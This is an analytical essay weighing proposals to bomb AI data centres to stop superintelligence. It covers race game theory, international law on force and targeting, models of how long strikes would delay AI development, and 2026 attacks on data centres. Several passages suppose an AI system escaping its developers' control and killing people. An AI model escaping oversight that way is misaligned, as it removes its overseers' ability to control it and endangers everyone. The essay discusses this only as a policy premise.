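These are good reasons for someone who fears ASI not to attack anyone, and they don't depend on trusting the government. One reader challenged the moral distinction, pointing out that states can be capricious too, and that the English Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules he had broken. On this view, force is acceptable when it follows known rules, and a state's force doesn't always do so.

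Some of the strike proposals also fail Yudkowsky's standard that lawful force must be predictable and avoidable. A government can read MIRI's limit on training runs and stay below it, so a strike for breaking that limit is fairly predictable. But it would find it much harder to avoid an attack under the European plan, whose red lines are blurred, or one that an American president orders because China seems close to AGI.

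### Whether force would be needed

Some opponents of strikes accept that ASI is dangerous but think that governments which understood the danger would stop pursuing it without being bombed. Katzke and Futerman provide most of the reasoning, although they argue against an American race to ASI, not the use of force. They start with two assumptions that supporters of a race already make: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

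If both are true, they argue, racing is very dangerous even for the winner. A rival might attack before the project finished. A system able to defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the ASI would have the same advantage over their own country and could stage a coup.

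Katzke and Futerman propose treating the race between the two states as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the prisoner's dilemma view with illustrative numbers, then rejects it.

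| What one state gets | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (4 rather than 3) but worse in the trust dilemma (2 rather than 10). In the trust dilemma, it should race only if it expects its rival to race. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure means little, but the example shows that if mutual restraint is valuable enough, a state needs only modest confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself.

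Katzke and Futerman also show how that confidence could fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If inspections brought the 20% below 10%, it would not. They therefore emphasise verification, which they think is feasible because an ASI project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

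This gives opponents of strikes some support. If Washington and Beijing both came to see the situation as a trust dilemma, inspections might achieve most of what MIRI expects the threat of force to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation, and add that a country which races makes its rivals more likely to race. But neither they nor Katzke and Futerman claim that goodwill would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave room for "carefully crafted deterrence measures", and Katzke and Futerman's plan for cooperation covers enforcement as well as verification.

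The model also depends on governments seeing the danger clearly. The reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pointed out that leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and that many of them think the winner of an AI race would benefit. The reader also recalled that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned it. MIRI also expects some outsiders to keep trying to build ASI.

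The critic of brinkmanship argued that if most governments took the danger seriously, they could cut off a rogue country's trade, chips and even internet access before considering war. MIRI also proposes trying most of these measures first, but would have the data centre bombed if they failed. The critic considers a threat to bomb one in a nuclear-armed country bad policy from the start. The argument that force is unnecessary therefore works well for the two leading powers, if they agree about the danger, but less well for a country that doesn't believe in it.

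### Diplomacy and the reputation of AI safety

A person can support a strike as a last resort and still think it foolish to say so. One reader of the *Time* article at first wished that Yudkowsky had called for a ban and left people to imagine how it would be enforced. Another feared that AI companies would now dismiss him as a lunatic and that everyone working on AI safety would suffer for it.

The line about air strikes dominated the response to the article. Shapira, who defends the article, thinks people remember only that quotation. Yudkowsky's proposals for tracking chips and capping training runs got much less attention, and a reader who came to his ideas through VICE would have learned more about nuclear war than about the reasons to fear AI. Stokes had a similar experience in 2026, when a few remarks about military options drew attention away from most of his report.

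The worst predictions haven't come true, however. A reporter asked about the *Time* article at a White House briefing, and Yudkowsky still has some access to politicians. He writes that when supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They later added limits on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. His own account is the only evidence that he influenced them, but politicians were at least willing to ask him. The row over Stokes also didn't stop the American and Chinese governments from agreeing to talks. This doesn't prove that calling for strikes was harmless, because a quieter campaign might have achieved more.

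Yudkowsky defends his bluntness by saying that if he had left out enforcement, critics would have accused him of not realising that somebody might have to enforce the treaty. He also objects to opponents quoting him as calling for "bombing datacenters". He says he never used those words and that his actual sentence was clearly about governments defending an international ban.

The debate Yudkowsky started has since become more specific. His article set no size limit for training runs, no standard of evidence and no review after an attack. MIRI's treaty includes a size limit and a review after an attack, so critics can now dispute particular clauses. The idea of striking data centres has also appeared without the universal halt that Yudkowsky considered essential. There is no sign that Stokes got the idea from him, and planners worried about a rival's technology would probably have thought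 of it anyway.

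## Whether acting as a coalition makes a strike lawful or legitimate

International law generally doesn't let a group of governments authorise what one government can't. Supporters of a treaty often compare a coalition strike to police work, which suggests otherwise. Coalition members can consent to force against themselves and bring votes to the UN Security Council, but their numbers don't give them a right to attack outsiders.

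One body of law determines whether a state may use force at all, and another determines what its forces may attack once fighting starts. People often confuse the two. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that the second binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A state with an excellent reason for war can therefore still commit a war crime if it attacks a building it may not lawfully target.

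### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations forbids member states to use or threaten force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is unlawful too. Yudkowsky and MIRI both want governments to announce in advance that they will strike. If the strike would be illegal, the announcement probably is as well, even if it deters the other state and no strike takes place.

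In *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on using force. A state can consent to force on its own territory, the Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself against an armed attack that is under way or imminent.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and doesn't mention imminent attacks. Some lawyers conclude that a state has to wait for the attack to begin. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and they usually start from the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of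 state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

Collective self-defence allows allies to help a state that has come under attack and asks for help. Their help adds military capacity but doesn't create a new legal ground for using force. If no member of a coalition faces an armed attack, acting together doesn't give them a right of self-defence.

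The Security Council can authorise force even if there has been no armed attack. Under Article 39 it decides whether something threatens international peace. It can then call for provisional measures (Article 40), impose sanctions (Article 41), or authorise force if it thinks sanctions have failed or would fail (Article 42). The threat doesn't have to come from an enemy. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace, and it could presumably reach the same conclusion about an unsafe training run, whatever the developers intended. But a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto it.

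A coalition without a resolution has none of these powers. In 1999, nineteen NATO countries bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop it driving Albanians out of Kosovo. In a chapter on pre-emption, Brookings (2007) explains that the war fell under neither of the Charter's two exceptions. NATO was protecting citizens of the state it was attacking, so this wasn't self-defence, and it had no authorisation from the Council because Russia had made clear it would use its veto. Article 53 of the Charter explicitly requires regional alliances to get the Council's permission for enforcement action.

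### Strikes on members and former members

Article XII, the clause on force in MIRI's draft, is easiest to justify when one member strikes another, because a state that joins arguably consents in advance to being struck if it breaks the rules.

States have signed comparable promises before. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member country over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after the Union's Assembly has decided to. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone if they couldn't agree on a joint response. Turkey cited this provision when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Article XII requires no collective decision, so it is closer to the Cyprus treaty, which is a discouraging precedent.

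The drafting could also be clearer, because members agree not to treat a proper strike as aggression but never explicitly consent to one. A government can also change its mind. Suppose China signs, later trains a model above the limit, and warns American bombers to stay away. Many lawyers think consent to force must exist when the force is used, so China could withdraw it. The United States would reply, fairly, that advance consent is useless if the offender can cancel it.

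But under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. If China's consent has lapsed, the ban on force applies again, and a permission in MIRI's agreement can't override it.

A state that has left the agreement is a harder case. Scher and colleagues would keep it subject to strikes, citing the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had withdrawn from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This precedent is weak because the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the Charter, which North Korea had not left, and the resolution didn't authorise force. A treaty can provide that some duties survive withdrawal, but it is hard to argue that a government that has publicly withdrawn still consents to air strikes.

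### Strikes on outsiders

Article XII can't authorise force against a state that never joined. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. However many countries join a treaty, they can't remove another country's protection under the Charter.

A widely accepted ban on ASI might in time become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty, unless they objected consistently while the custom was forming. But a duty not to build ASI wouldn't by itself give other states a right to bomb a state that broke it. The usual remedies for breaches of international law are protests, claims for compensation and sanctions.

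That leaves self-defence or a Security Council resolution. For most countries a resolution is a realistic route, and it is where a coalition led by the great powers would add the most. If the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council, found a training run in a mid-sized country intolerable, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia to authorise a strike. The strike would then be lawful even if Article XII didn't exist.

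MIRI's draft relies little on Security Council authorisation, since members may go ahead even if their appeal to the Council fails. Scher and colleagues could fairly say that a veto shouldn't decide whether humanity survives, but that is an argument for changing or breaking the law.

A coalition could not expect to get a Security Council resolution authorising a strike on a permanent member. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on force. Russia, Yudkowsky's example of a country outside the agreement, could therefore veto a resolution against itself.

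The middle-power coalitions are in the worst legal position because the states they most want to restrain are the United States and China. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would have members recognise the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. Members can agree to that definition, but it would not bind the two countries they would use it against.

### Can a training run be an armed attack?

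So the lawfulness of a strike on an unwilling great power depends on self-defence, which is the justification Article XII gives. Corn and Jensen considered a similar claim about China. They concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, or as a use of force at all, which would rule out a response in self-defence. They think some cyber interference would fall below the threshold for force, and so might be lawful where a missile strike wouldn't be.

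Their conclusion seems right for training itself. The developer is running computations on its own computers in its own country. Nothing crosses a border, and the people in charge may not intend to hurt anyone. If the resulting AI system later escaped control and killed people abroad, that still wouldn't obviously be an armed attack by the developer's country. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor spread over much of Europe in 1986, but no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked its country.

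The argument for a wider reading is based on the purpose of the imminence test. Webster wanted to make sure that force was really necessary. A state facing an army at its border can wait until quite late and still defend itself, so imminence is a good sign of necessity. With ASI, the last chance to act may come weeks or months before anyone gets hurt, so a state that waited until the danger was instant and overwhelming could lose the ability to defend itself. On this view, the test should be whether waiting would remove the last reasonable opportunity to prevent the harm. This is probably the best way to understand MIRI's reference to the "scale and speed" of the threat.

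Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue for allowing AI systems to authorise pre-emptive self-defence against threats that are not imminent, a position they call controversial. But their proposal still requires the threat of a grave use of force by somebody. Allowing a strike on a careless laboratory would mean relaxing the requirement that there be an attacker, as well as the requirement of imminence.

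The law therefore fits the fear of a rival's dominance better than the fear of losing control of AI. If China were building an AI to find and destroy American nuclear submarines, the United States could at least point to an enemy and a weapon, though it would struggle to show that an attack was close. MIRI's central case involves no such enemy, and a government that believed MIRI might be tempted to present the risk of an accident as a planned attack.

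In March 1967 the Liberian-registered oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. Lawyers now use the case to illustrate the plea of necessity, by which a state may break a lesser duty to escape a grave and imminent peril. The plea can't excuse a breach of the most basic rules, which include the ban on aggression. The case is an attractive analogy for defenders of strikes because nobody aboard the tanker had meant any harm, but bombing an abandoned wreck at sea is very different from bombing a working building on another country's soil.

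Article XII has another defect, which would be easy to fix. Article 51 requires a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council immediately, but MIRI's draft calls only for a public statement.

### Illegal but legitimate

An independent international commission concluded in 2000 that NATO's war over Kosovo had been illegal but legitimate. It was illegal because the Security Council hadn't approved it. The commission thought it was justified because diplomatic options had run out and the war freed most people in Kosovo from oppression.

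A decision is lawful if it follows the rules in force. Legitimacy is a looser idea, and roughly means that other people, including those who would have decided differently, have good reason to accept a decision because of who made it and how. A coalition can improve a strike's legitimacy without making it more lawful.

One reason a coalition might make a strike more legitimate is that other governments can check the evidence. In an article on preventive war, Brookings suggests that a coalition of democracies could authorise force when other bodies won't, and that its decision would be more legitimate than one government's. A state that can't persuade even its peers should hesitate, and the article gives Iraq as an example.

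This check is weaker among close allies, because they may share the same intelligence and the same mistakes. If China and the United States examined the evidence separately and both concluded that a third country was building ASI, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between the United States and Britain, because China and the United States would normally be eager to prove each other wrong. But they would also share an interest in keeping every other country away from advanced AI, so the third country might not be reassured by their agreement.

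### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that preventive force can be justified, but only within institutions that protect weak countries from unjustified attacks while avoiding unacceptable risks from inaction.

Under their scheme, a state that wants to act first makes a contract with a diverse group of states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council before using force and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards. That body also judges the states that opposed the action, and any state found to have made false claims or acted disproportionately can face sanctions, whichever side it took. If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

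Making the opponents accountable is a clever addition. A government that casts a veto to protect a friendly state normally faces no consequences if the danger turns out to be real, but under this scheme it might.

Article XII includes the contract that Buchanan and Keohane call for, and penalties for a bad strike. But it doesn't require anyone to see the evidence or vote before a strike, and the American and Chinese governments aren't impartial reviewers. The treaty would have to be rather different to meet Buchanan and Keohane's conditions.

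Evidence would be the first difficulty. A convincing case would probably rest on stolen documents or a defector, and presenting it would expose the source and warn the target. At the largest sites, a training run might also finish before the debate ended. A coalition could save time with a standing panel of technical experts who had access to secret material and applied criteria the members had already agreed on.

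In the review after a strike, investigators could examine power records and surviving chips, and question witnesses, to decide whether a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have no way to find out whether the run would have produced ASI. The review could therefore hold an attacker to the treaty's limits, but it would struggle to test the claim about extinction that justified those limits.

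The penalties would also become lopsided. Other governments could punish one that attacked a harmless data centre, but nobody would be left to punish a government that blocked an attack if the data centre then produced an ASI that killed everyone. Reviewers could still penalise an opponent of a strike for smaller failures, such as denying the existence of a cluster that inspectors later found.

The democratic alternative fits MIRI's plan badly, because China is supposed to lead the coalition. If a group of democracies bypassed the Council to attack a Chinese data centre, Beijing would see them as a hostile alliance, and their careful procedures might make little difference. A strike that the democracies approved over a veto would also be illegal, because states have never adopted Buchanan and Keohane's scheme.

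In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane later explored arrangements in which a state authorises others in advance to intervene on its territory. This is closer to what MIRI asks of coalition members, but it does not help justify strikes on non-members, which have given no such authorisation.

Some writers don't accept that good procedures can justify preventive force. Banta (2018) treats the 2004 proposal as one of the most sophisticated of its kind but criticises the whole approach. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects that a state must be morally liable to attack before others may attack it, and that a committee's approval can't make it liable. A government that doesn't know its laboratories are dangerous may not be liable, but the case for liability is stronger if it has seen the evidence, refused inspections and carried on. Besides giving diplomacy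 a chance, warnings and sanctions would make it harder for the target to say that it hadn't known.

### When a data centre is a military target

Once a strike begins, the law of armed conflict applies, and the attacker has to justify its choice of target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, divides all objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and allows attacks only on military objectives. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't joined the protocol, but the same rule binds them under customary international law.

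Article 52(2) requires that the object make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For data centres, the important words are "use", meaning what the armed forces are doing with the building now, and "purpose", meaning what they will do with it later.

Iran's attacks on Amazon's facilities in March 2026 led many lawyers to apply this test to data centres. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, both find that a commercial data centre can become a military objective if it supports military AI. According to Just Security, a data centre that processes military intelligence or helps to run AI weapons qualifies, but one that stores personnel files for park rangers doesn't, even if the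 rangers work for the army's engineers. If the attacker is in real doubt, it has to presume that the building is civilian.

Just Security also rules out attacking a data centre merely because it once trained a military AI. The armed forces have to be using the building now or planning to use it. A strike to punish a finished training run would therefore be unlawful without such use or plans.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to interpret "purpose". In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, argue that a data centre may qualify as a military objective before any army uses it, because a contract for military use can be enough to show what an enemy intends. They say exceptionally powerful computers that could run military simulations might also qualify. Just Security sets a stricter test, under which the building itself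 must be in military service or almost certain to enter it.

The broad view would help a government that wanted to stop a rival's AGI, since a huge AI cluster has military potential. It would also expose a large part of the American computing industry to attack in any war. Alcala and Nasu limit this view by noting that destroying even a valuable computer may bring no definite advantage if the enemy has others that can do the same job.

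### Sites with civilian and military users

The law has no intermediate category for dual-use sites. The legal expert Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, in the dominant view, once a facility contributes effectively to military action, the whole physical object can be a military objective. So a few racks of military servers could make an entire building a target.

The attack then has to be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Just Security describes two ways of counting that harm. The United States and Israel treat the building as a single military object, so they don't count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that loss does count. On both views, the attacker has to count harm to people in or near the building and foreseeable indirect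 physical harm, such as deaths after a hospital loses its computer systems. Losing access to a bank account for a few days probably doesn't count.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are much more restrictive. They conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres, because a missile can't hit only the military servers and the effects on water, transport and hospitals may be severe. Their conclusion is persuasive for a data centre on which a city depends, but it seems too sweeping as a general rule, because a remote site that mostly trains military models might have few civilian users to harm.

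MIRI's draft is looser than existing law because it lets the needs of the mission limit the duty to spare civilians. Under the existing rule of proportionality, an attacker must call off a mission if the civilian harm would be excessive, whatever the mission's needs.

The treaty's requirement to move chips into declared buildings could make matters worse, because ordinary AI services would then run in the places most likely to be attacked. Moffet and Travers, like Just Security, emphasise a state's duty to take feasible steps to protect its own civilians, for example by keeping military computing separate from civilian computing. A treaty could apply the same idea by requiring developers to train AI in buildings that no hospital or water company relies on.

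UNIDIR points out that the data centres behind a country's military systems may be in neutral states. An AI company could likewise rent chips in another country to train its model. A strike on those chips would be a use of force against the country that housed them, and the attacker would need a legal justification for that as well.

### The laboratory that is dangerous by accident

Suppose a company with no military customers is training an AI to discover medicines, and is about to unintentionally create a system that will escape control and kill everyone. For MIRI, this would be the strongest possible reason for a strike. But under Article 52(2) the data centre is a civilian object, because it contributes nothing to military action and destroying it would bring no military advantage, which Just Security defines as hindering the enemy's operations or helping one's own. Taken literally, the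 law lets an army destroy a server that stores drone footage but not the server used to train this AI.

Proportionality doesn't help justify a strike, however many lives are at stake, because an attacker may weigh harms only after showing that the target is a military objective.

A government might argue that the laboratory has a military purpose because any ASI would end up in military hands. That argument is speculative, and it conflicts with justifying the strike on the grounds that nobody will be able to control the system. It is hard to see how an uncontrollable system would contribute to its owner's war effort. The argument is much stronger if the fear is that the owner will be able to control the system.

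The law already deals with some civilian sites that could cause a catastrophe. Article 56 of the protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The drafters were worried about attacks causing a disaster, and don't seem to have considered a building that might cause one without being attacked.

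Coalition members could agree among themselves that an unauthorised cluster loses its protection from attack after a warning and enough time for the staff to leave. Even that would be legally doubtful, since governments have limited power to waive protections that belong to civilians. A state outside the agreement would not have consented to it, and its laboratory would remain a civilian object. A Security Council resolution that named the site might give the attackers a better legal argument, though lawyers dispute how far the Council can set aside the law of armed conflict.

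## How much delay the destruction of data centres would buy

Even a lawful strike would be hard to justify unless it delayed AI development long enough to be worth the deaths and the risk of war. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but most of the researchers would survive, along with their knowledge and any copies of their models on other machines. They could start again once they had enough computing power.

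The delay an attacker needs depends on its purpose. MIRI wants decades for safety research, so two years would help only if governments used that time to agree on a longer delay. A government that fears a rival's dominance might be satisfied with two years if it could finish its own project in that time.

### A simple calculation

A worked example shows what the delay depends on. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an attack leaves a country with a fraction *f* of its AI compute. Suppose also that its developers keep improving their algorithms, so that each year they need *g* times less computation for the same result. After *t* years, the surviving chips are worth *f* × *gᵗ* times the original stock. The country has regained its lost capability when that product reaches 1, which takes

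*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

| Share of compute destroyed | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.25 years |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

The delay grows slowly with the size of the attack. Destroying 99% of the chips instead of 90% only doubles the delay, even though the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every chip.

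Estimates of *g* are uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of 3. The other two columns show the delay if progress were faster, perhaps because AI systems did more of the research. With the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the 2.1-year delay would shrink to about two and a half months. But the AI systems doing the research would need chips, and in this example the attack has destroyed 90% of them.

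The current gap between the United States and China provides a rough check on the table's figures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The table shows a similar delay for a tenfold loss of compute, though the American lead is in a race where both sides keep adding chips.

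The formula assumes that the country never gets another chip. Suppose instead that it has 100 units of compute and was due to have 200 after a year, 400 after two and 800 after three. An attack destroys 90 units, but the chip factories keep delivering on schedule. The country then has 110 units after a year, 310 after two and 710 after three. That is 55%, 78% and 89% of what it would have had without the attack, up from 10% just after it. If *g* is 3, the country regains its old capability in about six months instead of 2.1 years, though it is still behind where it would have been.

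Losing chips also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If *g* fell from 3 to 2 after the attack, and no new chips arrived, recovery from a 90% loss would take 3.3 years. If it fell to 1.5, recovery would take 5.7 years. The true effect is hard to guess, because researchers could use the surviving chips to run experiments instead of to serve customers, and could copy ideas from developers abroad who had lost nothing.

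### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A more detailed quantitative model from 2026 includes both rebuilding and the slowdown in research. Its author estimated how much computation a developer would need to reach milestones including superintelligence, then calculated how long an attack would delay them.

The author started with a forecast of the world's compute and used Epoch AI's data to divide it among countries and sites. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, because the author assumed that the United States would partly block China from importing chips legally, smuggling them or renting them abroad. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then converts compute into algorithmic progress, so a country with fewer chips also improves its algorithms more slowly.

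The author estimates that strikes would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

In one of the mildest scenarios, the attacker destroys between 50% and 90% of a country's compute, which causes little delay because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacking chip production gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attacks come early. By the time governments have clear evidence of danger from powerful models, developers have already installed most of the chips they need. Attacking both compute and chip production adds little to the peak delay but stays useful for longer. The most effective scenario would be a long war rather than the single air strike most people picture. The attacker first destroys 90% of the country's compute, then destroys 90% of whatever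 the country adds each month, indefinitely.

The defending government can also take over the surviving compute. In the model, it gives nine-tenths of that compute, and nine-tenths of all later chips, to the leading AI company. The company uses all of it for research and development, whereas before the attack it used 37% of its best compute to serve customers. This reallocation nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip production. After a smaller attack, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

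An attack could leave the leading company with more compute than it had before, if the government then gives it most of what survives. In a made-up example, the company owns 20% of a country's compute and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government gives the company 90% of the remainder, it has 45% of the original total, more than twice what it started with. If the attack instead destroys 90% of the total, the company gets only 9%, so a large enough attack would still set it back. The author warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire in this way, by frightening the US government into concentrating its chips in one project.

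An attack would be harder for China than for the United States. An American attack would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, which the author considers enormously difficult. A Chinese attack would be almost infeasible, because China would have more to destroy and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home. China also relies on Nvidia's chips, so an attack on America's suppliers would damage its own AI industry. This is a problem for MAIM, because the country that is behind has the strongest reason to sabotage its rival but would find it hardest to do so by force.

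### What could make the delay longer or shorter

The model covers only the destruction of compute. The author leaves open whether cyberattacks or economic sanctions would work better, and mostly sets aside whether an attack would succeed. The attacker also has to know where the chips are. Epoch AI's public database covers 44% of the world's AI compute. If the same share held for the target country, destroying every site in the database would leave the country with 56% of its chips, and by the simple formula it would recover in about six months at *g* = 3. Governments have better intelligence than Epoch AI, but nobody outside them knows how much better.

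Other assumptions probably lead the model to underestimate the delay. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research and that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep building. The author concedes that private investors might not pay for new data centres that an enemy has promised to destroy, which would leave the government to decide whether to fund them. Attacks in the Gulf in 2026 have already made insurers more cautious. A broker quoted in iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou* said insurers were reluctant to take on some of the risks of data centres.

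The biggest difference between a coalition and a single attacker is whether the target can rebuild. The model describes a country that can go on buying or making chips. Under MIRI's plan, a country outside the coalition could do neither on any large scale. A small country that lost 90% of its chips would then be close to the formula's assumption of no rebuilding, and with its research also slowed, it might lose several years. If it did rebuild, the coalition could strike again. This is a good argument for a coalition that includes the chip producers, but it doesn't apply to a European coalition striking the United States, which could keep buying chips from any suppliers it could persuade or pressure.

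The value of a delay also depends on how much safety work is done during it. The strike model's author expects a country that has lost data centres to move its best project into protected sites under military or intelligence control, and to concentrate on defeating whoever attacked it. Its engineers might have two more years before superintelligence but spend less of that time on safety than they would have in peacetime.

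### Copied models and scattered chips

A trained model's internal numbers, called its weights, fit on ordinary storage. Developers save the weights repeatedly during a training run. If they keep copies at another site, a strike makes them lose only the work since the last copy and the time needed to find other chips. If the run has already finished, a strike can destroy the machines running the model without destroying the model.

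Some developers also publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. These open models usually trail the best private ones by months rather than years, so a developer that lost its own model could start again from an open one. Other companies would also be close behind. If the American lead over China is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, destroying the leader's data centres might delay a dangerous system by only that long unless somebody stopped the others too.

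Developers can protect chips by spreading them among many buildings. Answering customers' requests is easy to divide this way, but training is much harder. Mint, summarising the views of Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that small local sites can't replace the big clusters used to train advanced AI.

War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* argues for spreading computing across friendly countries, so that work can move when an attack disables one site. Its author leads Microsoft's defence and national security policy in Asia and acknowledges that the company would profit, but events in Ukraine give the idea some support.

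Strengthening the buildings helps less. Most industry standards for data centres deal with intruders, Martin told *Scientific American* (2026), and defending against drones or missiles is a different problem. Operators can put screens around vulnerable equipment and install systems to detect approaching drones, but detection is of limited use to a company that may not legally shoot them down. Some companies are considering building underground, despite the difficulties, or in space.

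### The Gulf

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence of how large commercial data centres would fare in a war. By mid-October that year, NBC News had counted 27 attacks on data centres. The attackers aimed to hurt their enemies' economies and armed forces, and none claimed to be stopping a dangerous AI. The attacks therefore show how vulnerable the buildings are and how willing governments have become to hit them, but they don't test whether a strike could stop a determined AI developer.

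The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* says it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit it. According to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and fire and water damage, and nearly 60 of its online services went down. Customers had trouble with bank payments and ride bookings.

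Cloud companies normally run several data centres in each region so that the others can take over if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this didn't work in the Gulf because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions, and according to Mint, most eventually did, using backups or data they could still reach. But in September, six months after the attacks, Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged sites.

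The delay to an AI developer would likewise depend on what it had copied. If it had a recent copy of its model in another country, it would need only new chips; otherwise, it might have to begin the training run again.

Iran probably wanted above all to make the Gulf states suffer for the war. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the attacks damaged those countries' reputation as safe places for foreign technology companies, on which they have spent billions. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in July and said the company provided cloud services to American military intelligence. According to Georgia Tech, American service members usually use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through an Amazon cloud for secret government data, but that doesn't show that the site in Bahrain ran any military AI.

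The United States and Israel also hit data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a March Bloomberg report cited in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region by August, and attributes one of those attacks to the United States. Neither account gives figures for damage or repairs at the Iranian sites, so they add little to estimates of delay.

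### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres in September. One drone hit a site in a Kyiv business district and killed four people in the area, and the attacks left about 100,000 households without internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the Kyiv site. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that such networks carry warnings to take shelter from missiles.

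Ukrainian companies had prepared for the loss of data centres. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. *Scientific American* reported that only about one in twenty customers was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* notes that much of Ukraine's other computing runs on Amazon's cloud and can move to another country.

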